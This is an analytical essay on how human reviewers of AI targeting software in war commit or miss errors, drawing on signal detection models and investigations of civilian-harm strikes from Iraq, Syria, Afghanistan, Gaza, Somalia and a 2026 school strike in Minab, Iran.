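Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. An army that scored its reviewers only on wrong nominations would give a perfect score to the reviewer in the last row, even though 12 groups of civilians remain unseen. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in the loop creates "a false sense of security". In this example, that criticism is too harsh for wrong labels, because the reviewer prevents 30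 strikes, but it is fair for unreported civilians.

### Setting the software for a person who checks

An army might try to make up for the limits of review by adjusting the software. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a person and an alarm as two detectors that monitor noisy, partly correlated information. Designers usually choose the setting that gives the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone, but Sorkin and Woods found that this setting is not the best one for the alarm and the person together.

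For example, suppose the army considers a wrong strike and a missed target equally bad, and the reviewer rejects 60% of wrong nominations and 11% of right ones whatever the software's setting. On its own, the software would make the fewest errors, 37, by nominating about 75 military and 12 civilian sites. Adding the reviewer at that setting raises the total to 38, because the reviewer removes seven wrong nominations and eight right ones. With a looser setting that nominates 83 military and 24 civilian sites, the software and reviewer together make 36 errors.

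These differences are tiny, but their direction makes sense, because a reviewer can remove an extra wrong nomination and can't add a missing target. Most people would consider a wrong strike far worse than a missed target, which makes the reviewer more valuable. The looser setting also gives the reviewer more to read, and Sorkin and Woods expect large gains only from settings that take the person's workload into account.

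Models of this kind often give the person more freedom than an approval step does. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), the person sees every item and applies a lower standard of proof to those the machine flagged than to those it did not. Here a nominated site has a 64% chance of being military and an unflagged one about 1% (ten of 960), so it would make sense to demand much stronger evidence about the unflagged site. At an approval step, however, the reviewer never sees the 960 unflagged sites and so never applies the higher standard.

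### Three places where a missing fact can lie

Whether review can catch the eight unflagged groups of civilians depends on where the information about them is. It may be visible in the evidence package, held elsewhere in the organisation, or missing because no sensor recorded it. The table divides the eight sites among these three cases, using invented numbers.

| Where the information is | Sites | Found by the reviewer | What review could do |
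|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the evidence package | 3 | 2 | Find the third by looking longer |
| Held elsewhere in the organisation | 2 | 0 | Find both by asking the right person |
| Recorded by no sensor | 3 | 0 | Notice that nobody has looked, and refuse |

A US strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed three men and seven children, shows how people can overlook something visible. The military's video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but the troops in the strike cell did not see the child, according to Dawn's *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10*. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed the strike, said that "you have to be looking for it", NZ Herald reported. The troops were watching video rather than approving software's nominations, but a reviewer with a file of images could miss a child in the same way. Said already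 knew that children had died when he watched the recording, so an ordinary reviewer would probably have been less likely to see the child.

People can also misread what they see. The New York Times describes a 2015 strike in Ramadi, Iraq, launched after US forces watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position. A military review later found that the object was a child. A second reviewer might have asked what it was. Looking longer at the same footage might not have answered that question, but it could have shown that nobody knew what the object was.

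Reviewers are less likely to find information held elsewhere because they have no reason to suspect that it exists. In March 2017, US aircraft struck a building in a mosque complex near al-Jinah in Syria. In a briefing transcript published by Airwars (2017), the investigating officer, Brigadier General Paul Bontrager, said that some of the intelligence team knew the complex was religious, but that this information reached neither the no-strike list nor the officer who approved the strike. He said staff had failed to pass on other important information at a change of shift. Military Times (2017) reports that people in the strike cell also knew where the mosque was.

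The approving officer could have found this out by asking what the buildings were for, but not by reading the file more carefully if the answer wasn't in it. A channel for passing on information can also be too narrow. In the Kabul strike, the teams operating the surveillance platforms could add context only through a secure chat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

It is less certain that the answer would have stopped the al-Jinah strike. Bontrager maintained that al-Qaeda was using the building for a meeting and that the rules would have allowed an attack after further approvals. He estimated that about two dozen men at the meeting died and thought there was probably one civilian casualty. Human Rights Watch's *Attack on the Omar Ibn al-Khatab Mosque* instead reports that about 300 people had gathered for religious lectures and prayer and that at least 38 died.

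Some information that might have settled the question was not in any military file. Residents told Human Rights Watch that people in the area knew about the religious lectures in the buildings. An overhead camera can record people arriving but not why they came. But prayer times were online, so anyone on the staff could have looked them up.

When no sensor has recorded the civilians, a reviewer can at most notice that nobody has searched and refuse to approve. If the detector raises no false alarms, it flags nothing at 68 of the 80 military sites. The reviewer finds civilians at two of these, and the other 66 all look empty. To protect the six groups of civilians still unseen, the reviewer would have to reject all 66 and give up 60 strikes that endangered no civilians nearby. With a detector that flagged only four sites, 72 would look empty and 12 of them would have civilians nearby. The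 reviewer needs a way to tell these sites apart, which the approval form doesn't provide.

### When the person and the machine miss the same people

A second look is most useful when the reviewer tends to notice what the software misses. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, put this into a formula for readers of mammograms. If the machine misses a share *M* of the cancers and the reader, searching separately, misses a share *H*, then

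chance that both miss = *M* × *H* + covariance.

The covariance is zero if the cancers that are hard for the machine are of average difficulty for the reader. It is positive if the same cancers tend to be hard for both, and negative if each tends to catch the ones the other misses.

Suppose civilians are visible in the images at 15 of the 20 occupied sites and hidden at the other five. The detector flags 12 of the 15 visible sites and none of the hidden ones, so it misses 40% of the total. A reviewer who searches the images alone finds civilians at ten of the visible sites and none of the hidden ones, so the reviewer misses 50%. If these failures were independent, the detector and the reviewer would both miss the same four sites, or 20%. But the reviewer finds only two of the three visible sites that the detector missed and none of the five hidden ones, so both miss six sites. The covariance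 between their failures is 0.1, which accounts for the two additional sites.

An army that multiplied the two miss rates would therefore expect a third fewer unseen groups than there are. It also can't assume the reviewer will always find a quarter of what the detector misses. If the detector flags only four sites because someone set its threshold too high, many of the people it missed are in plain view, and the reviewer would find about seven of the 11 visible groups, leaving roughly nine unseen rather than 12. If it flags only four because families have gone indoors, an equally diligent reviewer might find one more at best, leaving about 15 unseen.

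Strigini and colleagues also considered how the machine's success affects the reader. In their example, with illustrative numbers, 90% of cancers are easy to see and 10% are difficult:

| | Machine misses | Reader misses, if the machine missed it | Reader misses, if the machine marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cancers | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Difficult cancers | 41% | 90% | 40% |

A reader and machine together miss 18.9% of cancers. Making the machine ten times better on the easy cancers lowers this only to 18.7%, because readers do almost as well on those without its help. The same improvement on the difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Even with a perfect machine, 16.6% would be missed, because readers sometimes reject a cancer that the machine has correctly marked. Strigini and colleagues caution that readers may become less attentive as the machine improves, which would make these forecasts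 too optimistic.

The targeting example has a similar floor. A perfect detector for people in the open would flag all 15 visible groups, reducing the number unseen from six to five. Adding reviewers who study the same images would not reduce it below five either.

An army that audits its reviewers can also misread a correlation between their misses and the detector's. Reviewers who miss most of what the detector misses may be assuming that there is nothing to find where it flags nothing, or the people may have been invisible to both. Strigini and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in mammography, where a reader may do worse on cancers that the machine missed simply because those cancers are harder to see. Training reviewers about automation bias would not help them find the five hidden groups.

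### Do reviewers look beyond the cue?

People who review a machine's output sometimes use information it lacks. Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985), in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, tested this for the US Army by having 24 people, recruited through notices, classify simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile. The computer used four clues, each of which was right 60% of the time. A fifth clue, the aircraft's position on the screen, was right 76% of the time, but the computer didn't use it and participants had to learn its value for themselves.

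When the four clues split evenly, the computer could only guess, so it agreed with the fifth clue half the time. Participants who could overrule the computer followed the fifth clue in 72% of these cases when there were few aircraft and in 64.5% when there were many. Almost all of them did better than the computer could have done by chance. (Following the fifth clue every time would have given the right identification in 76% of these cases.)

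This is good evidence that people add something, but the participants could do more than someone who only approves or rejects nominations. They saw every aircraft, including those the computer called friendly, and could change its decision in either direction. The useful clue was also on the same screen. In targeting, an equivalent review would let the officer open any of the 1,100 sites and nominate one of the ten the software missed.

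In another condition, the computer picked out the aircraft whose clues conflicted most and had the participants judge those. They then followed the fifth clue in 71% of the evenly split cases, even with many aircraft on the screen. Referring cases this way works only when the computer's information reveals a conflict. A family in a basement that no sensor can see into creates no conflict, so nothing would prompt the software to refer the site to anyone.

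In the al-Jinah strike, staff looked beyond the target. Bontrager said that before the strike they saw a small person walk into the site with an adult, judged this person to be a civilian and told the approving officer. The officer took it into account and approved the attack. Staff noticed this possible civilian without any software alert, but nobody told the officer that the complex was religious. Noticing people on video is a different task from finding out what the video doesn't show, so success at the first is little evidence of success at the second.

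Wrong nominations can also use up the time a reviewer needs to look further. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, note that radiologists try to explain why a program has marked a harmless feature, which can cut short their search for cancers. Suppose the reviewer has eight hours for the 140 nominations, or about three and a half minutes each. If checking a label takes three minutes, about half a minute is left to look for people in the surrounding buildings. Removing the 50 wrong nominations before review would free almost three hours. Better labels could therefore reduce omissions indirectly, if the army didn't fill the spare time with more nominations.

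### Options the commander never sees

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes software that highlights one building and filters out the alternatives before anyone considers them. The commander can then approve or reject the building but can't compare it with a different target, another time or a different explanation of the evidence.

Suppose that at four of the six sites where nobody has noticed civilians, the launcher moves to an empty field every night. A strike there would destroy the launcher without endangering the family. If the software presents only tonight's strike on the building, the reviewer sees no reason to wait. Even a reviewer who learned about the family would have to choose between accepting the danger to them and giving up the target, unless someone else suggested the field.

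Talbert says this is "not automation bias", which he defines as giving too much weight to the machine's choice among options that people can see. That definition fits commission errors better than omissions. If a commander could have asked for alternatives but didn't because the software showed none, the result looks like an omission error. If nobody at the commander's level could retrieve the alternatives, the commander has made no such error, and whoever designed the filter or decided to use it without a way around it is responsible. Telling the commander to be more sceptical would help only in the first case.

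Filtering is not a mistake in itself. At ten minutes a site, studying all 1,100 would take about 183 hours, compared with 23 for the 140 nominations. Before software did the filtering, human analysts also discarded most possibilities. The argument that AI poses a special danger therefore depends on how much it filters, how fast, and whether anyone can recover what it discarded. Talbert offers little evidence on these points. He mentions reports about Israel's Lavender system but calls them politically contested, and he acknowledges that the crews in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns could see the alternatives.

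His own example comes from a training exercise, in which software monitoring hotel cameras failed to follow a man who left by a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise. The software gave that camera's footage lower priority than other feeds. When another sensor later suggested that he had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. The analyst could correct the software's omission because the footage still existed, the analyst had access to it, and the second sensor gave a reason to look. An officer approving a strike may have none of these, and reviewing footage after the strike cannot undo it.

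An enemy can exploit the same filter. Talbert cites accounts of Chinese military exercises in which decoy artillery drew the other side's strikes while real forces moved freely. Careful review could reject some of the decoys, which are wrong nominations like the bakery, but rejecting them wouldn't reveal where the real artillery is.

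## How often does each error appear in real strikes?

No army publishes a count of commission and omission errors. The closest substitutes are investigations into why strikes killed civilians. The most detailed ones cover American air wars in which people did nearly all the identifying. They can't be used to measure automation bias, but they show how often staff struck the wrong people or overlooked civilians without it. Any claim that AI has made either error more common has to be compared with that baseline.

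### Iraq and Syria before AI

*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) analyses the US military's confidential assessments of reports that its air strikes had harmed civilians in Iraq and Syria. The New York Times obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments through information requests and lawsuits. They cover strikes from September 2014 to January 2018. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for detecting objects in drone footage and other images, reached the two countries only in December 2017, near the end of that period, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026).

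The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Reporters visited the sites of 60 of these incidents, and in 35 cases found the exact point of impact and spoke to survivors and witnesses. The two sources give different shares:

| Factor in the strike | Cases in the military's files | Incidents at the sites visited | Civilian deaths and injuries at the sites visited |
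|---|---|---|---|
| Staff mistook civilians for the enemy | 4% | 17% | nearly a third |
| Staff did not detect civilians | about 20% | 37% | nearly three-quarters |

Undetected civilians are a more common factor than misidentification in every column, by about five to one in the files and two to one on the ground. The ground ratio is based on few incidents. If the percentages refer to the 35 sites, there were about six cases of misidentification and 13 of undetected civilians. Reporters also did not choose the sites at random.

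The shares overlap because one strike can involve several failures. Explosions of stored weapons or fuel, for example, played a part in half of the deaths and injuries at the sites visited. Much of the harm came from neither error. In more than half of the credible cases, someone walked or drove into the target area after the weapon had left the aircraft, though these cases account for only 10% of the casualties the military acknowledged. Nobody approving the strike could have seen those people on the target, but a wider camera view might have shown them approaching.

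Classifying a strike by error takes judgement. In July 2016, US special operations forces bombed three "staging areas" near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported killing 85 fighters. Khan found that the buildings were houses where about 200 villagers had been sheltering each night, and that more than 120 of them died. Khan classifies the strike as a failure to detect civilians, but it would fit just as well under misidentification, since the task force mistook houses for military positions. Reclassifying a strike that deadly could change the two errors' shares of casualties a lot.

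Some strikes clearly involved both kinds of error. In February 2017, US forces in Mosul were looking for a dark, heavily armoured car bomb. An air-support coordinator found a car whose windows seemed to be covered and, despite seeing no armour, identified it and the car behind it as bombs. The first car was a family's station wagon. People standing on the pavement beside it were visible in the video, but nobody mentioned them in the chat before the strike, which killed seven civilians. The tip about a car bomb gave the coordinator a description to match, much as a software label might have, and the coordinator accepted a car with one matching feature.

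People also followed nominations despite doubts recorded in their own files. Before strikes in the Syrian city of Tabqa in March 2017, the intelligence package on one supposed headquarters included a warning of "insufficient" evidence that only Islamic State used the building. The underlying reports were months old, and staff had one minute of video to check for civilians. The strikes killed at least ten civilians. A reviewer who read the package carefully could have questioned the headquarters label.

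### Why Afghanistan looks different

CNA, a US research organisation that has studied civilian harm for the military since the 2000s, gives a much higher figure for misidentification. It attributes about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan to mistaken identity (CNA, 2018). In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men.

The two figures describe different kinds of fighting. Khan's files concern air strikes, mostly on buildings and vehicles, while the Afghan figure also includes casualties that soldiers caused on the ground. When soldiers in a firefight or at a checkpoint shoot someone by mistake, they have usually seen the person and misidentified them, whereas bombs dropped on buildings kill people nobody saw. The Afghan figure is also a share of casualties, while the 4% in Khan's table is a share of cases.

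CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021), a summary of research on several thousand incidents, sorts civilian harm into three types of collateral damage and two of misidentification. In the full version, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) describe errors that can occur without machine assistance. In Iraq in 2003, a pilot applied correct information about a threat to the wrong place and attacked civilians and friendly troops there. Lewis and Ilachinski also warn that forces may fixate on a target and miss people passing through the area.

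The air-strike figures are probably the better baseline for targeting software that nominates buildings. They suggest that a reviewer who caught every misidentification would have prevented a minority of the deadly incidents, though that minority accounted for nearly a third of the casualties at the sites Khan visited.

### Kabul, August 2021

The drone strike that killed aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine members of his family involved both errors too. Intelligence had linked a white Toyota Corolla to particular locations, and the strike cell concluded that Ahmadi's Corolla was a vehicle of interest. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed the strike for the Air Force, considered that conclusion reasonable but found that confirmation bias then influenced the cell's later judgments. The cell was following several vehicles at once, without intelligence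 from the ground. Said also thought that the attack on US forces three days earlier had put operators on high alert and contributed to the bias (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

Accounts differ slightly on why nobody noticed the child who appeared on the video two minutes before the launch. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* quotes Said saying the staff "100% did not pick up on the child". KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports that the evidence was not visible to the strike cell at the time. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites the review's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video played a role. The staff made an oversight if an attentive viewer could have seen the child live, but if the picture was too poor for that, a better camera would have helped more than closer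 attention.

The two errors needed different remedies. Rejecting the Corolla as a target would have saved all ten people. Noticing the child might have delayed the strike, but the staff would still have believed that Ahmadi was carrying a bomb. Said recommended both a better cross-check on how staff interpret what they see and a review of how strike cells assess whether civilians are present.

### Patriot: a wrong label from the machine

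The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 began with software errors. The system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Kahn and colleagues use the Patriot as their example of an error of commission.

It is less clear how much the crews could have checked. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the battery had no data link of its own to the wider air-defence network, and that the crew had about a minute to decide. Others in the coalition had information that could have identified the aircraft. As with the translator in Airwars' fictional strike, the organisation was more responsible for the error than the people at the console.

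These incidents are not enough to calculate how often crews followed wrong labels. That would also require knowing how many times the software misclassified a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire, and those cases leave no crash to investigate.

Victims of friendly fire are easy to count, because an air force knows when an aircraft fails to return and who was flying it. CNA can therefore report that friendly fire caused 17% of US casualties during major combat in Iraq in 2003. But when a wrong label leads to the death of a family in a village, the attacker has no list of names to check.

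### Lavender and the number of people inside

The public evidence on Israel's Lavender system is testimony. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The officers said that Lavender had at one stage marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas, after which officers could adopt its lists widely. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

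If the 10% error rate held across the full list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed by mistake. But the list did not count strikes, and the sample measured agreement with the army's own criteria for Hamas membership, which may be broader than the legal definition of a lawful target.

The 10% is also the machine's error rate, and reviewers determine how many of those errors become errors of commission. If ten of 100 nominated names are wrong, reviewers who check only whether the target is a woman would probably let nearly all ten through. Reviewers who caught five of the wrong names and rejected no right ones would still leave about 5% of the approved targets wrong. Reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds per name and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes per name.

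Correctly identifying a target does not establish who else is in the house. The same officers said the army estimated occupancy by taking the number of people who had lived in a home before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who seemed to have left. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the military often relied on phone use across a wider area instead of watching the building. The officers told +972 that staff had checked how many people were in a house in earlier wars, but had largely stopped doing so. One officer described bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

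An average like this can be accurate for a neighbourhood but wrong for every house in it. Suppose ten houses had ten residents each and half of the residents have left, so the method gives five people per house. If the 50 who remain have gathered in two houses for safety, 25 in each, the estimate is five too high for eight houses and 20 too low for the other two. A commander who accepts up to 15 civilian deaths would approve a strike on any of the ten, including the two that hold 25 people. Khan's reporting suggests that such crowding happens in practice, because families in Iraq and Syria often huddled together as aircraft approached, and at Tokhar about 200 people were sharing four homes.

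The figure of five is a cue, like a "0" printed in the civilian box, so an officer who follows it without checking makes a commission error. If nobody made an estimate, the error would be one of omission. The testimony describes both a misleading number and a missing check, and an outsider can't tell which applied to a given strike.

The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It also said it assesses the expected civilian harm for every strike and does not attack when that harm would be excessive. Officers may have ignored these directives under pressure, or the witnesses may have seen only part of the process. The military could do much to settle the matter by releasing the estimates it made before strikes and the number of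 people who died in them.

### Maven in Somalia

Only one study here compares civilian harm before and after a military introduced AI. It covers alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven reached an airbase there, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars and The Intercept published the study jointly in November 2026, and The Intercept's version is titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The figures come from a summary of that article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

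| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also more than doubled. If each strike had been as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and more deaths per strike account for about 19. The share of harmful strikes also rose, but with samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap of about that size roughly one time in four if the true rate had not changed.

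The US government also loosened its rules for strikes in this period. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians, though the White House would not confirm it. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the Pentagon let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes. The looser rules were in force for about nine of the 24 months that the study counts as "before", which makes it even harder to separate their effect from Maven's. Dividing the four years at both March and December 2017 would help, but it would make the groups even smaller.

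Looser rules can raise the death toll without anyone making more errors. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* points out, in discussing the laws of war, that some civilian casualties result from a decision that the expected harm is acceptable, while others result from misidentifying the target or not knowing that civilians were nearby. The Somali totals combine all three.

The Intercept's article acknowledges that other factors contributed, and calls a firm conclusion about AI's role "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Its narrower claim, that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm, is sound. If AI had made strikes much safer, the share that harmed civilians should have fallen unless something else raised it, as the rules may have done.

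The Intercept, citing Manson's book, reports that early Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. These numbers may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. If "accuracy" means the share of objects that the models found, they missed most objects in those conditions, and staff who trusted them would have risked errors of omission more than errors of commission.

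Even a well-described strike can be hard to classify. Shabibi reports that during the 2019 raid on Islamic State's leader near Barisha, Syria, most US surveillance was pointed at the leader's compound. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. One man, Barakat, lost an arm, and two of his friends died. He said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

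If Barakat's account is right, the software may still have made no mistake, because there was a vehicle on the road. It was correct if it marked the object only as a vehicle and people then decided it was a threat. But if it marked the vehicle as hostile, that was a false alarm, and the commander who acted on it without checking made a commission error. In either case, the attack happened because Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, so detecting more objects protects civilians only if someone then identifies them.

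### Why unseen people leave few records

The military mostly investigated strikes from the air. In the 1,311 assessments, Khan found one visit to a strike site and two cases in which investigators interviewed witnesses or survivors. Investigators relied on video that often lasted seconds or minutes and frequently ended before rescuers dared to approach.

In June 2016 a US strike near Mosul University hit a fighter on a motorcycle. Khan found that it also killed five civilians and wounded four, including some under a fruit seller's tarpaulin and an ice-cream shop's awning. The military recorded injuries to two civilians, both visible in the footage before the strike.

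When staff mistake civilians for fighters, they may count the dead as enemies, which hides the mistake. In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 Pentagon study, CNA researcher Lawrence Lewis and a colleague argued that military reports probably undercounted misidentifications because of a lack of troops on the ground. Khan's figures support this. The share of incidents involving misidentification was roughly four times as high at the visited sites as in the files, while the share involving undetected civilians was less than twice as high.

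That seems to suggest that the files hide errors of commission more than omissions, but the comparison mainly covers strikes where the military had already accepted that it had harmed civilians. Someone mistaken for a fighter is at least recorded as a dead fighter, which a later investigator can correct, while the deaths of an unseen family in a basement may never prompt a file at all. Over a third of the credible cases began with investigations on the ground by journalists or non-governmental organisations. Where no such investigation had taken place, the true toll was nearly double what the military acknowledged.

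Outside counts of civilian deaths are far higher than official ones. Airwars has tracked at least 8,198 deaths from the US-led coalition's actions against Islamic State, while the coalition has admitted to 1,437. For Somalia since 2007, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 deaths, while US forces have confirmed five. Outside counts also have weaknesses. The Maven study counts at least 104 deaths in four years, more than Airwars' low estimate for the whole Somalia campaign, probably because the study also includes reports with weaker evidence.

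Official information about Somalia has since become scarcer. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), published by the anti-interventionist site Antiwar.com, reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. According to Oladipo, the command calls this pause temporary. While it lasts, readers of the public record cannot tell a strike that killed nobody from one that killed a family the attackers had not seen.

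### A machine's miss or a person's omission?

Even a complete list of unseen victims would not show how many died because staff trusted a machine. Suppose software fails to flag civilians at 100 sites where an attentive person could see them on video. Analysts working without the software notice the civilians at 50 of the sites. Analysts using it notice them at 30, because they look less carefully where it has flagged nothing. Civilians then go unnoticed at 70 sites, but 50 groups would have gone unnoticed without the software, so trust in the machine accounts for 20 omission errors.

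If all the civilians had been in basements, where no camera could see them, trusting the software would have caused no additional harm, but the strike record would look much the same.

Skitka's unaided students overlooked very little, but Khan reports that before AI had any large part in the process, American analysts often failed to notice or mention civilians visible in the footage. So an investigator who finds an overlooked child in the video of an AI-assisted strike can't assume that the software caused the oversight.

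Investigators' categories don't separate these causes either. CNA (2024), which analysed more than 2,000 cases, lists four general failures: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, cognitive bias and false assumptions, and not exploring ways to reduce harm. The third could include both undue trust in software and mistakes that involved no software. The military forms that Khan studied had no specific boxes for the causes of a fatal error.

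To tell the two apart, an army would have to record which areas the software searched, what it displayed, and which images the staff opened before approving the strike. It would also need a comparison group like Skitka's, of analysts who judged the same sites without the software's output.

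## Which error was the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and American target data still listed it as military.

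The Pentagon investigated the strike but has not published its findings, so most of what outsiders know about the American side comes from unnamed officials. Some say staff trusted a wrong label or expected software to warn them about old data. Others say that commanders set aside warnings they did receive, or that people made a kind of mistake that predates AI. The strike best fits the definition of a commission error, because staff acted on a wrong label that they could have checked. The other accounts mostly explain why nobody corrected the label.

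### The building and its record

People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) in March that officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war, had created the target's coordinates from outdated data. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had supplied the data, which included a code marking the school building as a military target.

The newspaper's own study of satellite images found that the Iranians had fenced the building off from the base between 2013 and 2016. They had also removed the nearby watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International for the same dates. A Washington Post article, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), dates the wall to 2015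 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The building had therefore been visibly separate from the base for about ten years before the strike.

Bloomberg's investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports that at least one American analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system with no link to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises earlier reporting, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. According to its headline, the analyst's note identified a school, but Bloomberg describes only remarks about modifications. A note such as "new wall and gates" would have given a targeting officer a reason to look again, whereas one identifying a school should have taken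 the building off the list.

The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

According to The Decoder, US doctrine offers an optional step called target vetting, a check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip that step on the first day of a campaign. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, reads the doctrine more strictly and argues that officers had to confirm a target's current status instead of accepting an inherited code, even if formal vetting was optional.

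The missiles almost certainly hit what the planners aimed at. A Reuters investigation, carried by Aaj News as *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence*, found that the only places struck within five kilometres over the first three days were the school and at least six buildings in the IRGC compound next door.

It is less clear what the planners thought the building was. One of the Post's sources said the military had identified it as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but did not know whether planners had confused the two. Officials cited by Bloomberg described an IRGC facility. These could be loose descriptions of a single record, or staff may have mixed up two records.

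### How many people died

Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to about 180. Straight Arrow News reports both Amnesty's figure and a later one from Iranian state media.

| Who gave the figure | Killed | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March | at least 175 | most | The New York Times |
| UN and Iranian officials, March | at least 168 | more than 100 under 12 | Livingstone |
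| Iranian state media, cited in July | at least 182 | at least 168 | Straight Arrow News |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 | Straight Arrow News |
| Bloomberg, September | more than 150 | at least 123 | Los Angeles Times |

Reports give 168 both as the total and as the number of children, so someone may have copied one figure as the other. The most detailed breakdown comes from Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who presented articles of impeachment against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to the Iranian Mehr News Agency (2026), Massie counted at least 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. These add up to 156, which is also Amnesty's total. This breakdown is hard to reconcile with the state media's figure, which includes only 14 adults.

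### Following a wrong label

A commission error requires a wrong cue from a machine. People at the DIA had created the label, presumably when the building was still military, and it became wrong when the building's use changed. But Centcom's staff encountered the site through software. Bloomberg reports that they entered it into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders, and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. The Post reports that Maven also ranked targets and issued their coordinates, while the Times' sources say that Centcom officers created the coordinates. In both accounts, staff acted on a recommendation without checking it against recent images, which fits Skitka's definition of a commission error.

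One could object that Maven only passed on a label from an old record, whereas Skitka's aid produced wrong instructions of its own. If that is all Maven did, a paper list would have led to the same strike, and "automation bias" would be a misleading name for the error.

Just Security suggests that Maven could have given the old label "a false aura of analytical confidence". A reviewer who knows that Maven combines 150 inputs might assume that several of them support the label, even though all the support comes from one entry in a DIA database. The reviewer would then be making the same mistake as an analyst who checks a target against a summary of the intercepted message it came from.

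The New Indian Express, explaining Bloomberg's findings, reports that confidence in the military label stayed high as the site passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers and commanders. According to the Ukrainian outlet Focus, one official involved in the inquiry said the lesson was never to be too confident. This does not show that Maven caused the confidence, because staff might have been just as confident in a DIA label without it.

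The number of reviewers matters less than whether each examines the building independently. If five people each studied a new image and each had an even chance of recognising the school, a wrong label would get past all five about 3% of the time. If they all relied on the DIA's entry instead, they would miss the error every time.

### What staff expected Maven to notice

Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. If they saw no flag and concluded that the record was current, they made an omission error.

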